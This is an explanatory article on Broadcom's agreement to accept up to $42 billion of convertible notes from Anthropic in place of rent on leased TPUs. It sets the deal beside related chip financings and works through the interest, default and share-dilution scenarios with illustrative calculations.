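# Broadcom's $42 billion loan agreement with Anthropic and the financing of custom AI chips

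## The agreement in brief, and the terms needed to follow it

Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent on AI chips. A convertible note is a debt that can turn into shares of the borrower. Broadcom is an American company that designs chips, including custom AI processors for a few very large customers. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and needs many such processors to train and run them. The chips in the agreement are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google develops with Broadcom.

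Two other sets of borrowing are easy to confuse with this one because they all became public within a few months and involve many of the same companies. In one, outside investors have committed tens of billions of dollars to separate companies that exist only to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. In the other, Broadcom has been seeking more than $50 billion to pay for the chips it is developing with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

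### How the agreement became public

The notes stayed out of public view for about six months. Before they became public, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom on April 6, 2026 for "multiple gigawatts" of additional TPU capacity, starting in 2027. The industry measures large amounts of computing equipment by the electric power it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. On June 1 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, as Fortune (2026) reported. The S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, and it contains the prospectus for investors. A company may submit a draft for review months before it becomes public.

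The first of the chip-buying companies followed eight days later. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led the deal, named Anthropic in the joint press release. But according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, a note in Broadcom's June report refers to Anthropic only as "a customer" and to Apollo as "an investor partner", which would have made it hard to work out from the accounts alone who owed what to whom.

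Reuters reported the $42 billion loan agreement on October 1, 2026, based on a prospectus that Anthropic had not yet published. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reproduces that report. Headlines listed under 龙玥's *报道：博通同意向Anthropic提供最高420亿美元贷款，用于租赁自家的芯片*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, suggest that stories about other parts of the prospectus had been circulating since September 29. Most outlets that wrote about the notes on October 1 relied on secondhand information. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, wrote that The Next Web had not seen the prospectus and could not verify the report.

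That changed on October 26, when Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the contracts attached. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits, which include the agreement on the notes (Exhibit 4.4) and a chip lease. The contracts show the outline of the deal, but Anthropic blacked out some of the numbers needed to value it, including the price of each pod of chips and several of the prices at which debt would convert into shares. US rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and not material. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, still left the share price and the number of shares blank.

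### What Broadcom is lending

"Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips" is an accurate headline that invites two mistakes.

Anthropic is renting chips rather than buying $42 billion worth of them, so it gets the use of the equipment but not ownership. It has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and the $42 billion in notes could cover about a third of that, according to the Reuters report in KSL.

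Anthropic can use the $42 billion loan only to cover the fees that its subsidiary owes Broadcom each quarter under the equipment lease. Rijo quotes the clause that rules out cash loans: "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash." When a fee falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for the amount instead of paying cash, and Broadcom then holds a claim on Anthropic.

It is still fair to call this lending, because accepting payment later, with interest, extends credit just as a bank does. Broadcom also has to pay its own suppliers in cash, whether Anthropic pays it in cash or with a promise to pay later. The contract lets Broadcom designate a financing partner, which could share that burden.

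$42 billion is the most Anthropic can borrow under the agreement, and it wrote in the prospectus that it did not expect to sell any of the notes before completing its share offering. Adding the full amount to Anthropic's existing debts would therefore count money that it had not yet borrowed.

Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would take in $42 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. This sales forecast is unrelated to the notes, and the matching figure is a coincidence.

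### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

Several companies help make the TPUs that Claude runs on. Google owns the architecture, or basic plan of the processor, and the software used to program it. Broadcom turns that plan into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and supplies the high-speed data links, power management and packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then fabricates the chip. Tom's Hardware describes this division of labour, and says Broadcom has the same arrangement with OpenAI, with OpenAI in Google's place. Broadcom calls any processor it custom-builds with a customer an XPU, so a TPU is one kind of XPU.

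Sources differ on who sells the finished product. In its account of the June financing, capefearadvisors describes Google as the seller and Broadcom as the designer. Broadcom's press release for the October financing, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), refers to the purchase of "Broadcom XPU AI accelerators" and networking equipment. Both may be right, since they describe different transactions. Under the lease behind the $42 billion agreement, Anthropic's subsidiary owes its fees to Broadcom.

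In the June and October financings, a newly created company buys the chips and keeps title to them. Anthropic rents the chips and does not have to run the buildings that house them. The June chips, for instance, are going into Fluidstack's data centres.

Several of the companies have more than one role. Google is involved in the chips and also holds a stake in Anthropic. Broadcom designs and supplies the chips, has promised to take Anthropic's notes, and backs much of the money that others have lent against the chips. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and is the other big AI lab among the Broadcom customers discussed here. In October 2025, it announced a plan with Broadcom for ten gigawatts of custom chips, which are not TPUs.

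Apollo and Blackstone provide the money. Both are alternative asset managers, which invest for pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals, mostly outside the ordinary stock and bond markets. Each manages more than $1 trillion. Apollo led the June financing with Blackstone as partner. In October, Blackstone took the riskier part of the committed loan, and the banks Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged the rest.

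### The financial terms, with a bakery

Four financial concepts recur below. An invented example, in which a bakery needs a $100 oven, covers all of them.

Under a lease, the oven maker keeps the oven and the bakery pays to use it, for example $26 a year for five years, a total of $130. The $30 above the oven's $100 price compensates the maker for waiting for its money and for the risk that the bakery closes. The bakery does not need $100 upfront, but it has promised the full $130 and generally cannot end the lease early, even if bread is selling badly.

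Now suppose the bakery would rather spend its cash on flour, so it gives the oven maker a convertible note for the first year's $26 instead of paying. The bakery owes $26 plus interest, and the maker may later exchange the debt for shares in the bakery at an agreed price. If that price is $2 a share, the note converts into 13 shares, ignoring interest. If the shares have risen to $3, those 13 are worth $39 and converting is attractive. If they have fallen to $1, the maker would do better to ask for its $26, provided the bakery can pay. The interest on Anthropic's notes is "capitalised", which means it is added to the sum owed instead of being paid in cash along the way. The actual conversion terms are more complicated than the bakery's.

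If the oven maker doesn't want to wait five years for its money, someone can set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity whose only business is this oven. The vehicle borrows $100, buys the oven and leases it to the bakery, then uses the rent to repay its lenders with interest. The maker gets its $100 immediately, the bakery owes rent as before, and the vehicle is responsible for the loan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes the same structure in the June financing, where the vehicle borrows money, buys racks of TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent.

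Lenders to a vehicle usually take a lien, a legal claim on the equipment if the loan isn't repaid. Some liens rank ahead of others. Suppose $80 of the vehicle's $100 is first-lien debt and $20 is second-lien debt. The bakery fails before paying any rent, and the vehicle sells the used oven.

| The oven sells for | First-lien lenders (owed $80) receive | Second-lien lenders (owed $20) receive |
|---|---|---|
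| $100 | $80 | $20 |
| $90 | $80 | $10 |
| $70 | $70 | $0 |

If the oven's price drops by $10, the first-lien lenders lose nothing but the second-lien lenders lose half their money, which is why second-lien lenders normally charge more interest.

In the last row, the first-lien lenders are $10 short. If the oven maker had promised in advance to cover such a shortfall, it would now owe that $10, even though it had sold the oven and been paid for it. Broadcom has made this general type of promise, called residual value support, and in the October deal the amount matches the first-lien debt. The promise is worth a lot to a lender because used AI chips are much harder to price than used ovens, as newer and faster chips keep arriving.

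### Four sums that are easy to confuse

Broadcom's search for about $50 billion to finance OpenAI's custom chips became public a week after the notes did. 第一财经's *博通计划为OpenAI定制芯片项目融资逾500亿美元* (2026) reported it on October 8, 2026. 財經's *博通尋求500億美元融資 為OpenAI訂購晶片提供支持*, which relays a fuller account from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the talks were at an early stage and that the parties expected to finish by the end of the year. Of the four sums below, this is the only one that was still under negotiation when it was reported.

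| Sum | Made public | Who lends | Who owes | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion, first vehicle | June 9, 2026 | Funds that Apollo manages, Blackstone and global banks | The vehicle, which repays from Anthropic's rent | Agreed | Apollo; Epoch AI |
| Up to $42 billion, convertible notes | October 1, 2026 (in effect since March 31) | Broadcom, which may designate a financing partner | Anthropic | Agreed as a ceiling; no notes expected before the share offering | Rijo; KSL |
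| More than $50 billion, OpenAI's chips | October 8, 2026 | Apollo and Blackstone among the firms approached | Not yet public | Under discussion | now財經; 第一财经 |
| $63 billion, second vehicle | October 26, 2026 | Blackstone, and lenders that Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arrange | The second vehicle, which leases the chips to Anthropic | Agreed, with deliveries from 2027 | Broadcom |

The $35 billion is rounded, and Epoch AI puts the debt that investors committed at $34.5 billion. Before the $63 billion figure appeared, Bloomberg reported in August that Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips, according to Dina.

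The column's $190 billion total means little as a measure of the credit Broadcom has arranged, because it combines different kinds of financing. The two vehicles borrow to buy chips and repay the loans from rent, whereas the $42 billion is a way of deferring rent. The OpenAI financing is for a different customer, and as of October no one had agreed to lend the money.

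## What Anthropic has leased, and how it fits a ten-gigawatt plan

Rent from a $125.2 billion lease funds payments on the notes. The lease grew out of a supply relationship that was much smaller a year earlier.

### From one gigawatt to four and a half

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, enough to draw more than a gigawatt of power. Press reports valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars. Google does not report the deal separately in its accounts but includes it in a backlog of cloud contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

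That first gigawatt was due in 2026, and reports name both Google and Broadcom as its supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* places it under the Google Cloud agreement. But Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in March that his company was "off to a very good start in 2026" in supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt, according to Verdict. Both accounts can be true if Broadcom provides the hardware and Google rents it out as a service, but it is hard to tell from them how much of the 2026 capacity Anthropic ordered directly from Broadcom.

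Tan also expected Anthropic's demand to exceed three gigawatts in 2027, according to Oninvest's *Broadcom shares are on the rise*. Within weeks, on April 6, 2026, Broadcom disclosed in a securities filing an agreement for Anthropic to "access through Broadcom approximately 3.5 gigawatts" of TPU capacity, beginning in 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes the passage. Added to the 2026 gigawatt, this brings the total to about 4.5 gigawatts.

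The 3.5 gigawatts are only part of what Anthropic committed to that day. According to Verdict, Anthropic can get the new TPUs through either Google Cloud or Broadcom, so it can use much the same chip as a cloud service or as leased equipment. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called the whole package "our most significant compute commitment to date" in the company's announcement. None of the companies published a price.

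Broadcom signed a separate agreement with Google to design and supply future TPUs through 2031. Its term would cover most of a five-year lease starting in 2027.

The April filing included a warning that Anthropic's use of the expanded capacity depends on its continued commercial success. In *Broadcom Inks Twin Deals With Google and Anthropic*, Quinn calls this a "get-out clause" and argues that Broadcom could be left responsible for billions of dollars of infrastructure if the AI market shrinks.

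Broadcom has warned its shareholders that Anthropic may end up using less than 3.5 gigawatts. This doesn't mean Anthropic can walk away from equipment it has already leased, so calling the warning a "get-out clause" probably goes too far. The prospectus describes the lease as a commitment, and some defaults would make much of the rent due at once.

In the same filing, Broadcom mentioned talks with unnamed "operational and financial partners" about deploying the chips. capefearadvisors identified one of them as Apollo, based on Broadcom's June report. So in April, Broadcom was looking for others to provide the money while warning shareholders that the customer might fall short.

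### The five-year equipment lease

Spread evenly over five years, the $125.2 billion that KSL reported comes to about $25 billion a year, or $6.3 billion a quarter.

The actual payments will be less even, mainly because the chips will arrive gradually. Deliveries under the April agreement start in 2027, so rent on those chips should begin then and rise as more systems come into use. Epoch AI expects lenders to release the money for the racks financed in June in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, which gives an idea of the pace.

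Suppose, for illustration, that the leased systems arrive in four equal batches, one per quarter, and Anthropic pays for each batch for five years from delivery. Rent would be about $1.6 billion in the first quarter and rise by the same amount each quarter, reaching $6.3 billion in the fourth. Anthropic would pay less than $16 billion in the first year instead of $25 billion, and its last payments would fall in the sixth year. Late deliveries would delay the bills further, and paying with notes would postpone some of the cash payments.

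Anthropic's mid-2026 accounts are consistent with most of its rent still lying ahead. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. If none of the Broadcom lease had started by then, that lease would make up well over a third of the total.

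The price per pod (a large group of chips wired together to work as one machine) is blacked out in the published contracts. Without it, outsiders cannot work out how many chips Anthropic is getting for its rent, or whether Broadcom is charging Anthropic more or less than other customers.

If the lease covers all 3.5 gigawatts, Anthropic will pay about $7.2 billion a year for each gigawatt. As a rough comparison, its cloud contract with Nscale, a London infrastructure start-up, costs more than twice as much per gigawatt. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026) gives the terms as roughly $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts, which works out at $16.3 billion a year per gigawatt.

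Much of the gap may come from what each price includes. A cloud provider normally charges for the chips, the building, the electricity and operating the machines, while a customer leasing equipment has to arrange the last three separately. The chips may also differ in price and performance. If the lease covers less than the full 3.5 gigawatts, Anthropic is paying more per gigawatt than estimated here.

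Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, gives a larger total of $161.2 billion for Broadcom's equipment leases, $36 billion more than KSL's figure. KSL's October 1 report describes one five-year lease. Rijo wrote on October 26, when the prospectus became public, and refers to leases in the plural. The larger figure may therefore include another lease or a later addition. If all of it also ran for five years, the average rent would be about $8.1 billion a quarter, but only KSL's $125.2 billion has a stated term.

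### What Anthropic owes its other suppliers

Anthropic also rents computing from the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains the terms in the October prospectus, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) updates the cloud figures from the November amendment. The prospectus gives the value of these contracts in dollars, so most of the power figures below come from earlier announcements and press reports, including those collected in *Anthropic's S-1* (Augment).

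| Supplier | Gigawatts | Dollars | Years | Firm or conditional | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About 3.5, if the lease matches the April agreement | $125.2 billion | Five years, probably from 2027 | Firm commitment, but Broadcom warned that use of the capacity depends on Anthropic's success | KSL; CRN |
| Google | More than 1, under the October 2025 deal | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Firm minimum | Sean; Cape Fear Advisors |
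| Amazon | Up to 5 | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Firm minimum | Sean; Augment |
| Microsoft | – | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Firm minimum, except for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver | Sean; Zinner |
| SpaceXAI | At least 0.3 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel from early 2027 | Zinner; Augment |
| Google and others, further TPUs | – | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, pricing and deployment | Zinner |

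Anthropic must pay the minimums in its three cloud contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

Sean divides each contract's minimum by its length and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. The Broadcom lease's annual average is higher than any of these and almost three-quarters of their total.

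SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion is a maximum, and Anthropic may never have to spend most of it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026). Zinner reports a much larger arrangement by October, with payments rising to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, and after that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

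The estimate for further TPUs is looser still, and Anthropic leaves it out of its table of contractual obligations.

Rijo's $269 billion is the sum of the minimums for the three cloud providers, which are $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, or $269.4 billion in all. Zinner takes the same three amounts from the October prospectus, so the calculation holds up. The figure went out of date within a week, when the amendment raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion and the total to $276.2 billion. It also excludes Broadcom and SpaceXAI, so it doesn't cover everything Anthropic had promised to pay for computing.

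Anthropic disclosed a wider total of about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in the amendment, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The three clouds account for about 31% of that total. Sean reports that only $69.8 billion, or 8%, falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Payments rise steeply after that, and payments on the Broadcom lease should follow the same pattern.

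### Where ten gigawatts comes from

No contract in the table commits Anthropic to ten gigawatts, and the figure is hard to trace to a target the company set. It is best read as a rough sum of announcements up to April 2026. The 2026 TPUs provide one gigawatt, the April agreement adds 3.5 through Broadcom, and Amazon's agreement adds up to five, for a total of up to 9.5. These commitments have no common deadline. Broadcom's deliveries start in 2027, and Amazon's contract runs until 2036. OpenAI's separate plan with Broadcom does specify ten gigawatts, so the figure is easy to attribute to the wrong company.

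By September, Anthropic's agreements totaled well over ten gigawatts. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted 14.8 gigawatts in agreements since October 2025, plus another one or two reserved earlier, according to a Russian summary, ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). One of the largest additions was a July agreement for up to two gigawatts of AMD's graphics processors, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Smaller additions included an agreement with Nscale and a $35 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda for about 350 megawatts in Texas, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) relays from Reuters.

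Sums like these can overstate how much capacity Anthropic will end up running. Amazon's five gigawatts and AMD's two are upper limits. The same power can also be counted twice, because one company may announce a data centre and another the chips that will go into it. For example, Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus that the data-centre company TeraWulf is developing, according to a contract Cape Fear Advisors found in TeraWulf's filings. If Anthropic fills that campus with TPUs from Broadcom, the 3.5 gigawatts would already include those 401 megawatts. Broadcom describes the $63 billion October financing as part of the capacity agreement it had already announced, so the chips bought with it do not add to the total.

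Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts from April are 35% of a ten-gigawatt total, or 24% of a 14.8-gigawatt one. If the 2026 gigawatt also counts as Broadcom's, the shares rise to 45% and 30%. Broadcom's role in Anthropic's hardware is larger than these shares, because it also helps make the TPUs that Anthropic uses through Google Cloud.

### Why lease chips as well as rent cloud capacity

This is probably partly because Anthropic needed more computing capacity than any one supplier could quickly provide. The Information reports that demand for Anthropic's products Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company in 2026, so it looked for capacity wherever it could find it.

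Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. That is a good reason to commit years ahead, but it doesn't explain the choice of Broadcom, since a long contract with a cloud provider would also avoid short-term prices.

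An equipment lease gives Anthropic a say in where the chips go, which a cloud contract usually doesn't. It can put them in buildings it rents separately, such as the Kentucky campus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus also reveals plans for Anthropic's own data centres. Chips age faster than buildings, and some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub, while its chip leases run for five. Anthropic could therefore replace the chips every five years and keep the site, but it would still be paying for the site if it no longer needed new chips.

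Leasing also spares Anthropic from buying the hardware. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, a tiny sum compared with the leases it had signed. Cloud contracts also avoid the purchase, but Broadcom will accept notes for part of the rent as well.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer AI models that compete with Claude, so a lab that relied on one of them would depend on a rival for its computing. Broadcom's main business with Anthropic, by contrast, is hardware. Quinn presents the mix of TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's processors as a way to reduce dependence on any single provider. In a prospectus passage quoted by Rijo, Anthropic says it manages its chips as "a single, fungible pool", meaning it can move work from one kind of chip to another.

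The Broadcom lease gives Anthropic a second route to TPUs, but Google still owns the architecture, and Broadcom is involved in both routes. A fault in a TPU generation or a delay at the factory could therefore affect Google Cloud and the leased equipment at the same time. Amazon's Trainium and AMD's processors offer more protection against such problems.

The contracts also differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) compares the company's buying to a hedging strategy, after it signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra Holdings, a seven-month-old start-up. SpaceXAI's capacity is the clearest hedge against a fall in demand. It costs about $37 billion a year at the full rate, but from early 2027 Anthropic can give 90 days' notice and stop paying. Anthropic would still owe an average of about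 $59 billion a year under the Broadcom lease and the three cloud minimums combined.

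## How the $42 billion in convertible notes works

The notes let Anthropic postpone part of that bill, at a price. Broadcom buys them under a Note Purchase Agreement, but instead of paying cash for each note, it treats some of the rent as settled.

### From unpaid rent to debt

In a hypothetical quarter when all the leased chips are running, the fee might be $6.26 billion, a twentieth of the lease's total. That would be a large bill even for Anthropic, which had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. Anthropic could cover $2.1 billion of the fee with a note. That is a twentieth of $42 billion, so Anthropic could do the same every quarter for five years.

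1. The fee falls due, and Anthropic's subsidiary owes Broadcom $6.26 billion.
2. The subsidiary pays $4.16 billion in cash. For the rest, Anthropic itself, the parent company, gives Broadcom a $2.1 billion note.
3. Three months later, Anthropic owes a quarter of the 9% annual interest, or $47 million. It pays no cash, and the $47 million goes onto the note, which now stands at $2.147 billion.
4. The next quarter's interest is 2.25% of the new balance, so it is slightly higher, at $48 million. After a year the note stands at about $2.3 billion.
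5. In the end Anthropic repays the balance in cash, or the balance turns into Anthropic shares.

According to Rijo's description of the agreement, the notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the principal every quarter. With this compounding, Anthropic's debt on a note grows by about 9.3% a year.

In the second step, Broadcom exchanges its claim for rent from a subsidiary for a note from the parent company, which is backed by all of Anthropic's business. That is probably an improvement for Broadcom. But a company that leases out equipment can usually take it back if the customer stops paying, and a note that Broadcom has accepted counts as payment for that quarter. Whether Broadcom could still take back the chips over an unpaid note would depend on how closely the contracts tie the notes to the lease.

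KSL's report gives no date by which Anthropic must repay the notes, and the amount owed depends heavily on that date. At 9%, a $2.1 billion note would grow to $2.5 billion after two years, $3.3 billion after five and $5.1 billion after ten.

### What Anthropic could owe after five years

If Anthropic issued a $2.1 billion note every quarter for five years, it would reach the $42 billion ceiling with the twentieth note and owe about $52 billion. The table shows how the debt would build up. This illustration assumes that Anthropic issues each note at the end of a quarter, every note carries 9% interest, and nobody repays or converts any before the end of the fifth year.

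| End of year | Rent covered by notes | Interest added | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.4 billion | $0.3 billion | $8.7 billion |
| 2 | $16.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $18.2 billion |
| 3 | $25.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $28.6 billion |
| 4 | $33.6 billion | $6.3 billion | $39.9 billion |
| 5 | $42.0 billion | $10.3 billion | $52.3 billion |

The last figure comes from the standard formula for a series of equal payments that earn compound interest: $2.1 billion × (1.0225²⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.0225. Interest builds up slowly at first because the notes are issued gradually. About $4 billion of the $10.3 billion in interest accrues in the fifth year.

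Equal quarterly notes are one of the cheaper possibilities. Anthropic might prefer to postpone as much payment as it can early on, when it has to pay for new chips that have not yet earned much revenue. If the contract allowed it to cover whole quarterly fees with notes, it would use up the $42 billion during the seventh quarter. It would owe about $60 billion by the end of the fifth year, because the notes would have had longer to grow.

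Both totals also assume that capitalised interest does not count toward the $42 billion limit. If it did, Anthropic would reach the limit in the seventeenth quarter of the equal-notes example, after covering less than $36 billion of rent.

Broadcom would also be waiting for this money. Broadcom (2026) forecast revenue of about $34.8 billion for the quarter that began in August 2026. A $2.1 billion note would be 6% of that, which Broadcom can probably absorb. But the uncollected total would keep growing, and by the fifth year it would exceed the forecast revenue for that quarter.

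### The right to bring in a financing partner

Broadcom may not have to wait for repayment on all the notes, because the agreement lets it designate a financing partner. Presumably the partner would pay Broadcom cash and hold Anthropic's notes. For example, if a fund paid $2.0 billion for a $2.1 billion note, Broadcom would collect most of its rent immediately, and the fund would earn the interest plus the $100 million discount.

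Anthropic would owe the same amount whether the notes were held by Broadcom or by a fund that held nothing else from the deal. But Broadcom would have more reason to be patient if Anthropic had a bad year, because it hopes to sell Anthropic several more generations of chips.

Broadcom could get its cash from a partner and still lose money if Anthropic defaulted, because a cautious fund might ask Broadcom to cover some of the fund's losses. KSL does not name a partner.

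### The 13% rate

Notes that Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%. The name suggests a time when Anthropic has broken a term of its contracts and has not yet fixed the breach.

According to Rijo, each note's rate depends on when Anthropic issues it. A breach in the third year would therefore raise the rate on new notes but leave older ones at 9%. A note issued during a breach would apparently keep the higher rate after the breach ends. Over five years, a $2.1 billion note would grow to $4.0 billion at 13%, compared with $3.3 billion at 9%.

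The agreement sets a price for notes issued during a breach of its terms, so Anthropic can keep using the notes through at least some kinds of trouble, though it may not be able to after a more serious default. Many lenders stop lending altogether when a borrower breaks the terms. The notes are therefore more useful to Anthropic as a reserve than a credit line that closes at the first problem.

### What happens to the lease in a default

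Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that certain defaults could make "a substantial portion" of its lease obligations, in KSL's words, due immediately and could limit its ability to use the notes to cover those payments. These defaults include payment defaults, in which Anthropic fails to pay what it owes, and performance defaults, in which it fails to do something else it promised.

Large leases commonly include clauses that make future payments due early. Without one, a lessor whose customer stopped paying would have to claim each quarter's rent as it fell due, for years, while the equipment lost value. Here, unusually, the lessor is also the lender, so one event can increase the amount due and reduce the credit available to pay it.

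Here is how that might look two years into the lease. With even payments, Anthropic would still have about $75 billion of rent ahead of it. In the equal-notes example it would have covered $16.8 billion of rent with notes and would have $25.2 billion of the ceiling left. If a default then made two-thirds of the remaining rent due at once, Anthropic would need $50 billion. The unused notes could have covered half of that. If the default also closed off the notes entirely, Anthropic would have to find all $50 billion in cash, at a moment when other lenders would be reluctant to help. (The two-thirds is a guess at what "substantial" might mean.)

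The unused part of the $42 billion can help Anthropic with a cash shortage that it foresees and manages within the contract. But it may not help after a missed payment, so Anthropic can't rely on it in a crisis.

Broadcom might choose not to demand the full sum. Forcing its largest AI customer into a cash crisis could cost Broadcom more than it recovered, and it would have to find new customers for many used chips. The clause would still give Broadcom a strong position in any renegotiation.

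### The cash in the restricted account

In April 2026, within a month of the agreement taking effect, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. KSL reports the deposit but not its size. As with a tenant's security deposit, the money still belongs to Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot spend it, and Broadcom can presumably claim it if Anthropic fails to pay.

Anthropic made this deposit before issuing any notes. Until it issues some, its cash is tied up and all it has in return is the right to request credit later.

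Anthropic may also have to add to the account "in certain circumstances". Such contracts often require more collateral when the debt grows or the borrower's finances weaken. The second kind of requirement would force Anthropic to lock up more cash when it had less to spare.

The deposit also raises the effective interest rate on the notes above 9%. Suppose Anthropic had to keep $20 in the account for every $100 of notes, and the account earned 4%. Anthropic would owe $9 of interest a year and earn 80 cents, for a net cost of $8.20. But it would have the use of only $80, so the effective rate would be a little over 10%. The 20% and the 4% are invented, and with a small deposit the rate would stay close to 9%.

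### How many shares the notes could become

If the notes convert into shares, Anthropic no longer has to repay them, and its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. How much smaller depends on the conversion price. The published contracts omit several conversion prices, so the estimates here use assumed ones.

Anthropic's listing provides a market price for comparison. In its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, it sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes this as a fully diluted valuation, which means it also counts shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees who hold stock options. Dividing $1.5 trillion by $83 gives about 18.1 billion shares.

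The next table converts the whole $52.3 billion from the five-year example at three prices. It assumes that the 18.1 billion does not already include shares for Broadcom's notes and that Anthropic issues no other shares in the meantime.

| Assumed conversion price | New shares | Broadcom's stake from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| $41.50, half the IPO price | 1.26 billion | 6.5% |
| $83, the IPO price | 630 million | 3.4% |
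| $118.855, the price on December 3, 2026 | 440 million | 2.4% |

At the IPO price, someone who owned 1% of Anthropic before the conversion would own 0.97% afterwards.

The December price comes from *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, which gives Anthropic's market value as $1.57 trillion. The share price had risen by 43% since the IPO but the valuation by only 5%, because the newspaper used a smaller share count. Its count of about 13.2 billion apparently leaves out shares that Anthropic has yet to issue. On that count, converting at $83 would give Broadcom 4.6% of Anthropic instead of 3.4%.

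If Broadcom converts at the market price, it exchanges $52.3 billion of debt for $52.3 billion of shares. The other shareholders then own a smaller percentage of a company that owes less, so on paper the value of their shares doesn't change.

The other shareholders lose when Broadcom converts at a price below the market price. If the agreement fixed the conversion price at $83 and the shares still traded at $118.855 when Broadcom converted, Broadcom would receive 630 million shares worth about $75 billion in exchange for $52.3 billion of debt. Its gain of almost $23 billion would come from the other shareholders. If the shares had instead fallen to $41.50, those 630 million shares would be worth only $26 billion, and Broadcom would be better off demanding cash.

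This reasoning assumes that Broadcom decides whether to convert the notes, but KSL reports only that they "could be converted", which leaves open who decides. If Anthropic could force a conversion at a fixed price, it could repay Broadcom with shares worth less than the debt after a fall in the market. If the conversion price followed the market price, Broadcom would receive the same value, but a fall in the share price would mean more dilution for Anthropic's existing shareholders.

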